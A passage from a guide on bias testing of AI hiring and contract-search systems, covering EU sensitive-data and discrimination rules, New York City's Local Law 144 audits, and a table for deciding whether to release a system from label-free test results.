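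The Omnibus also changed the rules on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved an existing exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other kinds of AI. They may process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, but they must limit access to the data, keep it secure and eventually delete it. They must also show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. A firm may therefore have to explain why a swap test with invented names is not sufficient. An ethnicity inferred from a surname is likely to count as sensitive. Holstege and colleagues note that gender and age are not among these special categories.

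European discrimination law already applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. It covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Holstege and colleagues cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80 per cent of whom were women. A ranking that penalises career breaks might raise a similar issue, although an employer can defend it by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

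New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023 under Local Law 144, and in September 2026 Guey and colleagues described the audits as an annual duty. The rules the city began enforcing in 2023 centre on selection rates. For each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and for combinations of them, the auditor divides the selection rate by that of the category with the highest rate. This calculation does not account for who was suitable, so the system in the first example would get a perfect ratio of 1 for sex while rejecting 75 per cent of suitable women and 50 per cent of suitable men. A firm that hires in New York should check the city's current rules before relying on an audit.

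### Deciding whether to release the system

The person who approves the system will have results from many label-free tests. They should give much more weight to evidence that the finished system makes worse decisions because of a name than to a score computed from the vectors alone.

| Label-free finding | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the name costs one group more interviews, and the difference exceeds that from swapping names within a group | Stop the release | The qualifications are identical, so no label could justify the difference |
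| A program that checks whether contracts agree cannot separate clauses from their opposites, even with matched wording | Stop the release | The program cannot do its main job |
| Selection rates differ between groups of real applicants | Get labels | The groups may differ in suitability, or the system may make more mistakes about one of them |
| Adding a career break lowers an applicant's rank | Get labels | People must judge whether the break affects suitability for this post |
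| A clustering audit finds a group that the system often rejects | Get labels | The group may be less suitable, and someone must find out who belongs to it |
| A search ranks a reworded clause below an unrelated one from the same customer | Get labels | Lawyers must find out how often this spoils a real search |
| A probe can predict gender from the vectors | Record | The ranking may not use this information |
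| An association test links men's names with competence | Record, and run a swap test on the posts concerned | The link may not affect decisions |
| An association test finds nothing, or a supplier reports a good audit score | Record | Other word lists or audits may give a different result |

"Stop" means the firm fixes the fault and repeats the test. If the fix is to remove names, the firm must test other clues to gender or ethnicity instead. "Get labels" means the system should not make decisions about people until the firm has the labels. In the meantime, the firm could run the system alongside its recruiters without showing them the ranking.

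Before it sees any results, the firm should decide how large a gap in error rates it will tolerate and how many labels it will collect. If 100 labels per group show error rates of 10 and 15 per cent, the confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 14 points. This is too wide to justify either approving or rejecting the system, and whoever signs off should know in advance whether to respond to such a result by releasing the system, delaying it or collecting more labels. The firm should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the encoder, because a new version produces different vectors.
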